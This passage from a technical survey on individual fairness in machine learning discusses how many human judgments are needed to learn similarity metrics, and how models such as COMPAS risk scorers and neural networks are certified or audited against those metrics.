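where b is the share of the population that lies close to a typical person and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If everyone has 10 per cent of the population close by and the researcher accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 53 representatives. They would need about 530,000 triplet queries, which is more than the number of pairs. For broad coverage, then, the method may not reduce the total number of answers at all, only the number of numerical ones.

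Ilvento describes her guarantees as conservative and suggests skipping candidates who are very close to existing representatives. A researcher can also sort a smaller sample and rely on trained classifiers for everyone else, if the records allow it.

### Constraints on random pairs

Jung and colleagues avoid sorting anyone, and their bound depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, not on how many pairs exist. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of cases that its models can divide into yes and no in every possible way. For linear rules on eight features, it is nine.

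The theorem compares the average violation on the judged pairs with the average violation on new pairs. Once the number of randomly drawn pairs is well above the VC dimension times some logarithmic factors, the chance of a large gap between the two averages falls exponentially. The same is true of the number of people in the data. A researcher therefore doesn't need judgments on all 17 million pairs of COMPAS defendants.

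The theorem is much less useful for deciding how many judgments to collect. The number of pairs it requires grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted gap, so halving the gap multiplies the number of pairs by about 16. For linear rules on eight features and a permitted gap of 0.1, the theorem's constants give no guarantee until there are more than 100 million judged pairs, drawn from billions of people.

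The numbers are this large because the guarantee covers every model in the class at once. Checking one finished model takes far fewer judgments. Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value, shows that 185 fresh random pairs are enough to measure that model's average violation to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

### Fitting a matrix

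A Mahalanobis distance on p features has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries in its matrix, which is 36 for eight features and 5,050 for a hundred. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, prove that the number of random triplet queries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns. There are fewer unknowns if only a few combinations of features matter. The number of these combinations is the rank r of the matrix, and a matrix of rank r has about r × p unknowns. If a judge of college applicants reduces a hundred features to talent and work ethic, the rank is 2 and there are about 200 unknowns instead of 5,050.

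Jain and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a metric that ignores most features completely does not further reduce the number of judgments needed, although they note a slight gain in many realistic cases.

The guaranteed error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The constants are again large. For eight features and rank 2, even under favourable conditions, the theorem requires more than 7 million triplets to guarantee that the fitted matrix scores within 0.1 of the best one on a standard penalty for wrong predictions. Researchers can expect to need far fewer in practice, but they can't use the theorem to estimate how many.

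A lender also needs the distances themselves, and a matrix that predicts triplet answers well may still give the wrong distances. To recover the true matrix, Jain and colleagues have to assume they know how the probability of each answer depends on the difference between the two distances being compared, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends the results on triplets to non-linear distances. If the researcher has no features describing the people, they must also infer each person's position from the answers. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites a result that order d⁸ n log n noisy triplet queries, each chosen using earlier answers, are enough to place n items in d dimensions. For three dimensions, the factor d⁸ is 6,561.

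### Many people answering a few questions each

If all judges share one similarity metric, it doesn't matter who answers which triplet query, so a thousand people could answer ten each. Questions about preference are harder to divide among judges, because two people who agree on how similar the applicants are can still want different kinds of applicant.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study this case. They assume that each judge has an ideal option in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it, and that everyone measures closeness with the same Mahalanobis distance. With d features and K judges, each judge must answer at least

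d + d(d + 1)/(2K)

questions on average. The first term finds her own ideal, and the second is her share of the matrix. With ten features, one judge alone would need 65 answers, while 55 judges would need 11 each. These minimums assume that every answer reveals exactly how much closer one option is than the other. With noisy choices between two options, the count grows at the same rate apart from logarithms, but the constants are larger. The questions must also cover at least 66 different options.

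Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if options are described by d features and each judge answers d or fewer questions, the answers generally provide no information about the judges' shared metric, even with infinitely many judges. Each judge has an unknown ideal with d coordinates, and for any metric, some ideal would explain her answers. This seriously limits a company that has a few choices from each of a million users and describes its options by hundreds of features.

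Wang, So and Vinayak also describe an exception. If the options fall into categories that each vary in only a few ways, a few answers per judge can determine the metric within each category, and the researcher can combine the results. They tested this on synthetic data. A triplet query avoids the problem because it specifies the person to compare the others with.

Canal and colleagues tested the shared metric on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, each described by three numbers. When they used fewer than 20 answers per person, one metric for everyone predicted preferences slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With more answers, the separate metrics did better, probably because people's metrics did differ.

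### Hidden scores and the choice of questions

In the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons determines how precisely the researcher knows the difference between two scores. If n independent answers favour one option with probability p, the standard error of the difference is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

If 100 answers comparing two options split 73 to 27, the estimated difference between their scores is about 1, give or take 0.44 at 95 per cent confidence. For N options with similar scores, compared in random pairs, estimating each difference with a standard error of s takes about 4(N − 1)/s² answers in total. A hundred options and a standard error of 0.2 would take 9,900 answers.

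Questions that judges nearly always answer the same way reveal little about the size of the difference between the options. When judges favour one option 99 per cent of the time, each answer gives about a twenty-fifth as much of this information as an answer on an evenly split pair. For a similar reason, Canal and colleagues' guarantee for recovering the metric weakens when some differences in distance are very large.

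A perfectly reliable judge could sort the same hundred options with about 660 well-chosen comparisons. Choosing each question based on the last answer matters even more when the researcher wants high precision. Finding the doctor's angle to within 3 degrees takes 20 chosen questions, or about 60 that split the range at random points. Getting to within 0.3 degrees takes 36 chosen questions, or about 600 random ones. This is why Hiranandani and colleagues call methods that learn passively from comparisons inefficient.

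Random questions have other advantages, though. A wrong answer to one of them only shifts the estimate slightly. Many people can answer random questions at the same time, because no question depends on an earlier answer. Jung and colleagues' guarantee also requires random pairs, because violations on the hardest pairs wouldn't represent violations on new pairs.

### What noise costs

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer makes a chosen question safer. Suppose a judge gives her usual answer with probability q, and her errors are independent. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that the majority of n answers is wrong is at most

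e^(−2n(q − ½)²).

For a pair that a judge answers consistently 86 per cent of the time, as in the kidney studies, about 18 repeats bring the chance of a wrong majority answer below 1 per cent. At 55 per cent consistency, it takes about 920. These figures come from a cautious bound, and an exact calculation gives 7 repeats at 86 per cent and about 540 at 55 per cent. In both calculations, the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the judge's margin over 50 per cent, so halving the margin quadruples the repeats.

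If a procedure depends on all its answers, being 99 per cent sure of the result requires being more than 99 per cent sure of each answer. For a 20-question search, the bound gives 30 repeats of each question, or 600 answers. Sorting 1,000 people from one representative would take 54 repeats of each triplet query, or 540,000 answers. These figures assume that every question is hard. A researcher could avoid most of the repeats by stopping early on questions that the judge always answers the same way.

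Repeated judgments by the same person are unlikely to be independent, because she may remember her earlier answer or misread the same entry in a record every time. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two of her answers means that 18 repeats carry about as much information as four independent judgments, and that no number of repeats carries more than five would.

Using a different judge for each repeat removes the effect of memory, but the majority answer then reflects the panel's views rather than one person's. Both Jain and colleagues and *Metric Learning in an RKHS* assume statistically independent answers, so their counts of required judgments are too low if the answers are correlated.

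Triplets derived from ratings can far outnumber the judgments behind them. One former juror's ratings of 200 defendants yield nearly 4 million possible triplets but contain only 200 judgments. If she misjudged one defendant, every triplet that includes him may be wrong.

### Who is similar, and how similar their scores must be

Some decisions can be made with much less information than a full specification contains. Shah asks how many answers a researcher needs to repair a model. Repairing a model means changing its scores to meet the judges' standard while keeping the largest change to any score as small as possible. The repair depends on which pairs the judges consider similar and on the tolerance.

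In one family of cases, n people have scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The judges consider neighbours similar in alternating pairs: either the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on, or the second and third, the fourth and fifth, and so on. The researcher doesn't know which. With 11 people and a tolerance of 0.02, the options are as follows:

| What the researcher knows | Largest change to any score |
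|---|---|
| The tolerance, but not which pairs are similar | 0.40 |
| Which pairs are similar, but not the tolerance | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.04 |

A researcher who knows only which pairs are similar can give both people in each pair the same score, which satisfies any tolerance. Shah proves that in this family the change is at most twice the smallest possible if the tolerance is at most half the gap between neighbours.

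Finding the similar pairs takes few judgments here, because one pair can stand for all the pairs of its kind. If judges answer similarity questions consistently 86 per cent of the time, the researcher needs at most 136 answers for 95 per cent confidence, whether there are 11 people or 11,000. Real populations rarely have this structure, and without it the researcher would have to ask about many more pairs.

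Getting close to the smallest possible change takes many more answers. The number of tolerance answers needed to come within a fraction α of it grows with n²/α². With more people between 0 and 1, the gaps between neighbours shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the researcher must estimate the tolerance n times as precisely. This takes n² times as many answers, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of answers.

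Suppose judges accept a gap equal to the tolerance half the time, and a gap 0.05 larger about 8 per cent of the time. Shah's lower bound implies that coming within 10 per cent of the smallest change with 95 per cent confidence requires an average of at least about 85 tolerance answers for 11 people and 8,500 for 101. This assumes that judges' uncertainty, measured in score points, stays the same as the gaps shrink. If judges could distinguish small gaps better in larger populations, the number of answers needed would grow more slowly.

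Shah's more general results suggest asking only as many questions as the decision requires. If a lender will accept any repair that changes no score by more than 0.05, the researcher can stop once the answers show whether such a repair exists, even if some pairs remain uncertain.

### The counts and the studies

The studies with human judges collected hundreds or thousands of answers, a reasonable number for estimating a few weights but far fewer than the worst-case guarantees require. Shah had ten judges answer every similarity question, while Dorner and colleagues mostly collected one answer for each training pair. Ten answers on one pair show how much judges disagree about it, but ten answers on different pairs are usually more informative for fitting a formula, as long as the errors are independent.

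| Goal | Count in theory | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| One trade-off between two errors, to within 3 degrees | 20 chosen questions per judge | Ali and colleagues: ten judges, each with a short search and 15 test pairs |
| Distances of 1,000 people from one representative | About 10,000 triplet queries and of order ten numerical questions | Wang and colleagues' former jurors: 4,000 ratings of 200 defendants, no triplet queries |
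| A Mahalanobis matrix on eight features | In proportion to 36 unknowns, with a large constant | Shah: 10,000 similarity answers on 1,000 pairs, for two matrices |
| A shared metric and 48 personal ideals, with three features | At least 150 exact answers in total | Canal and colleagues: about 64,000 choices between colours |
| Average violation on new pairs to within 0.1, for every linear rule on eight features | More than 100 million random pairs | Jung and colleagues: 2,150 answers, giving 1,432 constraints |
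| Near-optimal repair for 101 people in Shah's example | At least 8,500 tolerance answers | Shah: 12,000 tolerance answers from 60 judges |
| Predicting which sentence pairs deserve equal treatment | No specific bound | Dorner and colleagues: 5,490 training labels |

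## Proving that a model satisfies a given similarity metric

However many judgments go into a similarity metric, it restricts nothing until someone checks a model against it. Suppose the judges' answers have already produced a distance d and a tolerance ε. The check takes both as given, so any errors in them carry over to the result. Shah states the requirement as follows. For every pair of people x and x′,

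if d(x, x′) ≤ 1, then |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ε,

where h gives each person a score from 0 to 1. A certificate is a proof that a model meets such a requirement for every input in a stated set.

In Dwork and colleagues' definition, the permitted gap shrinks as two people become more alike. Here the permitted gap is the same for every pair within distance 1, so it is the full ε even for two people at distance 0.1. Shah points out that if the judges said only what gap they would accept between similar people, scaling the permitted gap with distance is an extra assumption.

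The requirement also limits the score difference for some pairs that are further apart. Under a Mahalanobis distance, three steps of length 1 can join two people at distance 3. If every record along the way is a possible input, the two people's scores can differ by at most 3ε.

For a fixed list of people, a computer can check every pair, so no proof is necessary. The 5,829 COMPAS records, for example, form about 17 million pairs. It is harder to show that the model also satisfies the metric for defendants who aren't on the list.

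### A linear scorer

Take a model that scores people by 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ plus a constant, and a Mahalanobis matrix M with 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If two people's records differ by v₁ on the first feature and v₂ on the second, they are within distance 1 when

v₁² + 9v₂² ≤ 1,

and the gap between their scores is |0.1v₁ + 0.3v₂|. With w for the list of weights, the largest possible gap is

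√(wᵀM⁻¹w) = √(0.1²/1 + 0.3²/9) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

The worst pair differs by about 0.71 on the first feature and 0.24 on the second. Since 0.14 is below 0.15, the model passes at a tolerance of 0.15 for every pair of people, including people not yet observed. It would fail at a tolerance of 0.1.

Now suppose the second feature records gender as 0 or 1 and the metric gives it no weight, so the 9 in the matrix becomes 0. Two people who differ only in gender are then at distance 0, but their scores differ by 0.3, so the model does not satisfy the metric.

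### Why a network is harder

One formula is enough for the linear scorer because the gap between two people's scores depends only on how the two people differ. In a neural network, the same difference might move one applicant's score by 0.01 and another's by 0.5, so the checker has to find the worst pair anywhere in the input space.

Engineers already had methods for checking adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as an image, don't change the output. These methods usually give a local guarantee, which covers the region around one fixed input. Someone could check a thousand applicants this way and still have no guarantee for the next one. A global guarantee covers all pairs of people, so the checker has to let both people in a pair vary at once.

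Yes-or-no decisions are also hard to certify, because anyone just above a cut-off has a near-identical neighbour just below it. If the metric treats all small differences in continuous features as irrelevant, only a model that gives everyone the same decision can satisfy it for every possible pair of people. Researchers who certify decisions therefore either require equal decisions only for people who are identical except for protected attributes such as race, or certify people one at a time and report how many pass.

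### Searching all pairs

*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) treats the check as an optimisation problem in which a solver looks for the largest gap between the model's outputs on any two inputs that count as similar. The model is certified if the solver proves that this gap is within the tolerance. Any similar pair with a gap above the tolerance is a counterexample.

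Their metric sets a separate limit on the difference in each feature. In the experiments, protected attributes could differ freely and all other features had to match. They tested 24 models, which used linear or curved (polynomial or radial) rules, on four datasets about credit, income and fraud with 8 to 20 features each. The verifier proved 10 models fair, found counterexamples for 10, and reached no conclusion on the other four, all of them polynomial. One income model predicted that a 60-year-old white professional earned over $50,000, but changed its prediction when his race was changed to "Other".

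The linear models could be certified with little loss of accuracy. John and colleagues trained one version of each model with the protected attribute set to zero in every training record. All four linear models trained this way passed, and their test accuracy was within about two percentage points of the ordinary versions. But two of the four radial models failed. A radial model compares each new person with the training examples, so a protected-attribute value that was absent from the training data can still change its prediction.

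*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) extends the search to networks. The curved functions inside a network are hard for a solver to handle, so the paper encloses each one between straight-line pieces. With 32 pieces, the error for one such function is about 0.00001. The solver then brings an upper and a lower limit on the worst gap closer together, and the upper limit is valid whenever the user stops the solver.

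The method accepts a Mahalanobis distance, but it replaces the set of similar pairs with a larger box. In the linear example, the box allows any v₁ up to 1 together with any v₂ up to 1/3. The largest gap in the box is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the largest gap among similar pairs is 0.14. The verifier therefore can't certify the model at a tolerance of 0.15, even though the model satisfies it. The method is sound, because it never certifies an unfair model, but incomplete, because it can fail to certify a fair one. The overstatement grows with the number of features and would be about sixfold if 40 features contributed equally.

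The researchers tested the method on four datasets with 40 to 144 features after processing. Removing gender or race from the inputs was not enough to give a useful guarantee, because the limit on the gap already exceeded 0.5 for pairs only 0.25 apart. Networks trained with the solver in the loop had much smaller guaranteed gaps. For a network with 100 neurons on income data, the guaranteed gap at distance 0.2 was 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for the same network trained with SenSR. Balanced accuracy rose slightly on average, but plain accuracy was clearly lower than for networks that only dropped the sensitive features.

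Training the 100-neuron network took nine hours. Checking a finished network is much faster. The solver gave limits for networks with about 4,000 neurons after three minutes, though these limits tended to be looser for larger networks. Training a network that will pass takes most of the time, which helps to explain why later work describes global methods as limited to a few dozen neurons.

Another option is to divide the input space into regions, as *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) does. It simplifies the network within each region by removing neurons that have no effect there, then looks for either a certificate or a counterexample. Developers can then say which kinds of applicant the guarantee covers and what share of the input space they make up. That share can be misleading, because a region that fills half of the input space may contain hardly any real applicants.

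### Adding noise to the inputs

Smoothing avoids the search by changing the model. The developer makes many copies of an applicant's record, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and uses the share of favourable decisions as the score. The noisy copies for two similar applicants largely overlap, so their scores can't differ much, whatever the original model does.

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, prove this for any distance that adds up weighted differences between features. If the probability of each noise value t is proportional to e^(−2d(0, t)), two people at distance d get scores that differ by at most

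(e^(2d) − 1) / (e^(2d) + 1),

which is never more than d. At distance 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.46. The guarantee is global and doesn't depend on the size of the model. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that distance depends on differences between records, so it should also work for a Mahalanobis distance that gives every direction some weight.

Smoothing makes the model less able to distinguish between applicants. If all the distances are half as large, the noise must spread twice as far, and more detail is lost. Yeom and Fredrikson also prove a guarantee for Gaussian noise, and they report that networks smoothed with it were often about as accurate as the originals on four real datasets. In practice, a developer has to average over a sample of noisy copies instead of all possible ones, which adds some sampling error to each score.

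They also suggest reversing the usual procedure of asking people for a metric and then checking the model against it. A researcher can work out the smallest metric under which the model is already fair, then ask people whether they accept it. For the linear scorer above, that metric is 0.1|v₁| + 0.3|v₂|, so a unit of the second feature counts three times as much as a unit of the first. Judges may find it easier to evaluate such a metric than to construct one. For a complicated network, though, the smallest metric is hard to compute.

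### Certifying one person at a time

A local certificate proves that everyone who counts as similar to a given applicant, including people who have never applied, would get the same decision as her. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović et al., 2020) divides the work between two parties. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a new list of numbers, so that similar people end up close together. For each person, the producer then computes a box that is certain to contain the new lists of everyone similar to her. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on these lists and proves that its decision is the same throughout the box, without needing to know the similarity rule.

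The rules are logical statements that people can read, such as "all categories except race match, and every number is within 0.3 standard deviations". On income data, this rule allows ages to differ by about four years. The main tests used small encoders, mostly with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and compared ordinary training with training for fairness. In the selected results below, "both" means that certain categories may differ freely and numbers may differ slightly.

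| Data and similarity rule | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race may differ | 90.9% | 100% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| COMPAS, numbers may differ slightly | 32.1% | 79.0% | 65.1% | 62.3% |
| COMPAS, both | 30.9% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| Health records, both | 24.7% | 97.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
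| German credit, both | 68.0% | 95.5% | 69.2% | 49.8% |
| Law school, equal rank within racial group | 56.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% | 75.8% |

Certification was easy on the COMPAS data when only race counted as irrelevant. The share of defendants certified fell when small numerical differences also counted as irrelevant, because more defendants then had a similar neighbour on the other side of the cut-off. A defendant without a certificate may still have been treated fairly, since the box can contain points that don't correspond to any real similar person.

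A high certified share can be misleading, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to certify. On the German credit data, the classifier was certified for 95.5 per cent of applicants, but its balanced accuracy was no better than chance. Its plain accuracy was 70 per cent, while always predicting the most common outcome would have been right for 71 per cent of the test applicants.

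The method also works for somewhat larger networks. For a network with 200 hidden neurons, an exact solver certified 92.6 per cent of people in the income data and took 32 seconds per person. A faster approximation certified 91.4 per cent and took about one second per person.

Photographs need a different similarity rule because comparing them pixel by pixel reveals little about whether two people are alike. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) use a generative model, which can turn an image into a list of numbers and back. One way they find the direction for an attribute such as pale skin is to subtract the average list for images without that label from the average for images with it. Moving a face's list along this direction changes the face's skin tone, and all the resulting faces count as similar to the original.

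They then use smoothing to show that the classifier gives all these faces the same label. The guarantee is local and holds only with high probability, but the method works for image networks that are too large for an exact solver. The researchers report increases in certified fairness of up to 90 per cent over their baselines, without a significant loss of accuracy. The guarantee covers only the faces that the generative model produces, so it depends on how well that model represents a change in skin tone.

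### Averages over a population

A global certificate has to cover even absurd inputs. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, give the example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. They certify an average instead. For each person in a sample, they bound the largest gap between that person's score and the score of anyone similar. They then bound the average of these gaps for the sample and for any population that differs from it by no more than a set amount. This could help a lender that trained a model in California and wants to use it in other states.

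Their method is fast because it also replaces the set of similar people with a box and passes only the box's upper and lower limits through the network, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. They trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop. The next table gives accuracy followed by the certified average gap for networks with two layers of 256 neurons, tested on US census data.

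| Training method | Income | Employment | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed | 82.0%, 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2%, 0.995 | 74.3%, 0.639 | 70.9%, 0.899 |
| Penalty on each person's certified gap | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
| Penalty on the certified average for shifted populations | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

Scores only run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.000 gives no information about the model and doesn't prove that it is unfair. The strictest training produced useful limits but reduced accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points.

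These are averages, so a limit of 0.042 would still allow one person in ten to have a gap of 0.4. They also come from a sample of 1,000 people, and by Wicker and colleagues' formula, the sampling error at 95 per cent confidence can be as large as 0.043. Allowing for that error would double the limit for income.

More recent work has returned to guarantees for all inputs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair before training, when it is probably easier to verify, and then trains it in a way that preserves the property. The researchers report global certificates for the trained models on every dataset they tested. This avoids one weakness of the earlier approach, in which a developer could spend hours training a network and then find that it failed verification.

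### What an audit can establish

A statistical audit tests a sample of cases and gives a confidence statement instead of a proof. John and colleagues ran 50,000 random tests on each of six credit models and found no violations, although their verifier had found a counterexample in two of the six. If the tests were independent, an auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in fewer than about 6 of every 100,000 such draws, but a model within that limit can still have a counterexample.

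An auditor is more likely to find a violation by searching for one than by drawing pairs at random. A program starts from a real applicant's record and changes it to move the score as much as it can while keeping the distance within 1. Wicker and colleagues use this kind of search to find lower bounds on the worst gap. A violation found this way is conclusive, but a search that finds nothing may have missed the worst neighbour, and a larger sample of applicants wouldn't correct that.

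Most of the verification methods require access to a model's weights, but a regulator can audit a company's model even if it is only allowed to submit test cases. An audit can also concentrate on realistic applicants, whereas a verifier may reject a model because of a pair of applicants that would never occur.

Shah's experiments use sampled pairs in this way. The tolerances were 0.039 and 0.063, the median gaps that Black and white judges had accepted half the time. A model trained with a looser tolerance of 0.1 violated these tolerances on 22.1 per cent of the sampled pairs. Training with the judges' tolerances reduced the violation rate to 3.4 per cent, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent.

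Shah then took the first model and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. The violations disappeared from the sample, and accuracy didn't change because every score stayed on the same side of 0.5. A court that used 0.5 as its cut-off would make the same decisions. But the probabilities became less informative, and their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244. Anyone who reads a certificate about scores therefore also needs to know how those scores become decisions.

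### Where the certified metrics came from

The certification methods need a metric, but the researchers who developed them seldom asked anyone what it should be.

| Study | What the guarantee covers | Source of the metric in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues, 2020 | All pairs | Chosen by the researchers: only protected attributes may differ |
| Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020 | All pairs | Linear models trained on the same data |
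| Ruoss and colleagues, 2020 | One person at a time | Logical rules written by the researchers |
| Peychev and colleagues, 2021 | One image at a time, with high probability | A generative model and labelled images |
| *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, 2022 | All pairs | Fitted to the data, or weights chosen by the researchers |
| Biswas and Rajan, 2022 | All pairs, region by region | Chosen by the researchers: protected attributes should not matter |
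| Wicker and colleagues, 2023 | An average over a population | Fitted to the data |

None of these seven studies used a metric learned from people's judgments about fairness. When researchers fitted a Mahalanobis distance to data, they usually trained a simple model to predict gender or race from the other features, removed the directions that helped the prediction, and weighted the remaining directions equally. The resulting metric depends on which features correlate with gender or race, and no judge has said how much any of the other differences should count.

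The studies that did learn from people didn't prove that a model satisfies the learned metric. Wang and colleagues fitted distances to former jurors' ratings but didn't check a model against them. Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs filtered by human judgments and measured how often it gave both members of a test pair the same verdict. Shah fitted matrices to judges' answers about similarity, but the training experiments replaced two of the features the judges had seen, sex and the severity of the charge, with two COMPAS scores. As Shah acknowledges, the matrices no longer have their original meaning on the new features, so the violation rates from those experiments don't measure compliance with the judges' standard.

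The two methods that use a Mahalanobis distance fitted to data could use a matrix fitted to judges' answers just as easily. They can also handle networks large enough for records as short as those in the COMPAS data, so the gap isn't due to the mathematics.

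## What a check leaves open when the metric is learned

Certifying a model against a metric fitted to judges' answers would prove only that the model satisfies the fitted metric. The model could still fail the judges' own standard, depending on how far and in which direction the metric departs from it.

### How an error in the metric reaches the guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that no two people's scores differ by more than the fitted distance D′, and that D′ overstates the true distance D by at most α. Then for every pair u and v,

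|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) + α.

The guarantee weakens by the size of the error, so Ilvento can accept a small α. If α is 0.05, two applicants whom the judges would put 0.1 apart may get scores 0.15 apart.

The effect is less obvious when the rule sets one tolerance for everyone within distance 1. Take the linear scorer again, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on two features. Under a fitted matrix with 1 and 9 on its diagonal, the largest gap between similar people was 0.14, so the model passed at a tolerance of 0.15. Now suppose that a perfect record of the judges' views would have given the second feature a weight of 4. The largest gap is then

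√(0.1²/1 + 0.3²/4) = √0.0325 ≈ 0.18,

and the certified model fails. The worst pair differs by about 0.55 on the first feature and 0.42 on the second. The judges would put these two people at distance 1, but the fitted metric puts them at 1.37, so the check never counted them as similar.

An error in the other direction is safe, but it can make the check too strict. If the true weight is 16, the largest gap is 0.125, and the certificate at 0.15 still holds. But at a tolerance of 0.13, the check would reject the model even though it meets the judges' standard. The developer would then have to shrink differences in treatment that the judges had accepted.

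A developer who is unsure of the weight can run the check with the smallest plausible value. If people's judgments narrow the weight to between 8 and 10, the largest gap is at most 0.146, so the model passes at a limit of 0.15 for any weight in that range. If they only narrow it to between 4 and 16, the model fails at 4 and passes at 16, and the developer needs more judgments.

Mukherjee and colleagues follow the same error through training. They imagine an auditor who makes changes to people's records that the true metric counts as small, and they bound how much the model's average loss can rise. Most terms in the bound shrink as the training data grow. The term for the error in the metric doesn't:

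2LδR² / √ε.

Here R is the largest distance between any two people, δ is the largest error in a squared distance, divided by R², L is how fast the loss can change with distance, and ε limits the auditor's average change. If L and R are both 1, ε is 0.04 and δ is just 0.01, the term is 0.1, on a loss that might run from 0 to 1. More records of who repaid a loan won't reduce it. Adding comparable pairs may not reduce it either if the people in each pair also differ in relevant ways.

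For people whom no judge has seen, Ilvento's estimates are nearly safe for most pairs, but not for all. A proof that covers every pair under such a metric therefore supports only a claim about most pairs under the true one. Rothblum and Yona (2018) proposed a similarly weakened requirement for a different reason in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. They show that a model can satisfy individual fairness on its training data and violate it in the wider population, even when the metric is known. They therefore require only that a random pair of similar people be treated similarly with high probability. Someone seeking a global certificate wants a guarantee for every pair, but a learned metric may not support one.

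The exceptions may also do disproportionate harm. Training uses wide permitted gaps to improve accuracy, and the permitted gap is too wide wherever the metric overstates a distance. A model could therefore have many of its large gaps on the pairs that the metric gets wrong.

All of this assumes that a true distance exists. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* drops that assumption because a judge's sense of similarity may not satisfy the triangle inequality. In that case, every metric is wrong for some pairs, and no calculation on the fitted formula will identify them.

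### Pairs near the similarity limit

A rule with a cut-off at distance 1 is sensitive to small errors in the distance. Suppose two people differ only on the second feature, by 1/3, and a model scores them 0 and 1. If the second weight is 8.9, their distance is 0.994, and at a tolerance of 0.1 the developer has to move each score by 0.45. If the weight is 9.1, their distance is 1.006, and neither score has to move unless a chain of similar people links them. Shah gives the general result that, for scores of 0 and 1, an arbitrarily small change in distance can switch the required correction between (1 − tolerance)/2 and zero.

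Errors in the tolerance do less damage. If the right tolerance for this pair was 0.11, each score should have moved by 0.445 instead of 0.45. Such errors can add up along a chain of similar people, but Shah proves a limit on their combined effect. With 11 people, an error of 0.01 in every tolerance changes the required correction by at most 0.05.

The linear scorer's largest gap doesn't jump in this way, because when one pair moves outside the limit, a slightly closer pair remains inside, with a gap almost as large, though a real list of applicants may contain no such pair.

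The limit also falls where the judges' answers are least settled, because Shah set it at the distance where a pair was equally likely to count as similar or not. Under the fitted curve, the probability that a majority of judges would call a pair similar is 62 per cent at distance 0.9 and 38 per cent at distance 1.1. The rule imposes the full requirement on the pair at 0.9 and no direct requirement on the pair at 1.1.

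Scaling the permitted gap with distance removes the jump, so increasing a pair's distance from 0.994 to 1.006 would raise its permitted gap by about 1 per cent. However, this scaling assumes more than the judges said.

### Acting before the standard is settled

A lender may have to correct its scores while it is still collecting judgments. Shah illustrates the drawback with five people, here called A to E, who have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The scores of similar people may differ by at most 0.05. The judgments collected so far fit two possible standards of similarity. Under one, A is similar to B, and C is similar to D. Under the other, B is similar to C, and D is similar to E.

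If the lender knows which standard applies, it moves each score in a similar pair 0.1 towards the other. If it has to satisfy both candidate standards, the similar pairs connect all five people in a chain of four links, so A and E can be at most 0.2 apart. The scores become 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and A and E each move by 0.4. The lender knows that a correction of 0.1 would be enough under either standard, but it can't make it without knowing which pairs to move.

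The extra movement needed to satisfy every candidate metric, rather than just one, can grow with the number of people, but a positive tolerance limits it. At a tolerance of 0.05, satisfying all the candidates never takes more than 19 times the movement needed for the strictest one, however many people the lender scores. Ruling out a candidate can reduce the movement needed to satisfy the rest, but never increase it.

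Shah also describes how to decide whether a small enough correction exists while some answers are still uncertain. The lender first enforces the rule on every pair that might be similar, at the smallest plausible tolerance. If the correction is within its limit, the lender can apply it, because the result satisfies the true standard, whatever it is. Otherwise, the lender enforces the rule only on pairs that are certainly similar, at the largest plausible tolerance. If that correction also exceeds the limit, no acceptable one exists. In the five-person example, the strict version requires a movement of 0.4 and the lenient version requires none, so a lender with a limit of 0.2 has to ask more questions.

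Standards can also change after certification. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under an old standard that lets neighbours differ by up to 1/3. A new standard limits the gap to 1/6 between the two lowest scores and between the two highest. Moving the scores in each pair 1/12 towards each other satisfies the new standard but widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old one. To meet both standards, some scores have to move by at least 1/6. A lender that still owes people the old protection therefore has to repeat the old check after every update.

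### Meeting the rule by giving less information

Shah's training experiments on COMPAS show how a model can comply while appearing to give up little. Shah trained small neural networks with a penalty when the gap between the outputs for two people was too large for the distance between them, then counted how many sampled pairs within distance 1 exceeded the judges' tolerances of 0.039 and 0.063.

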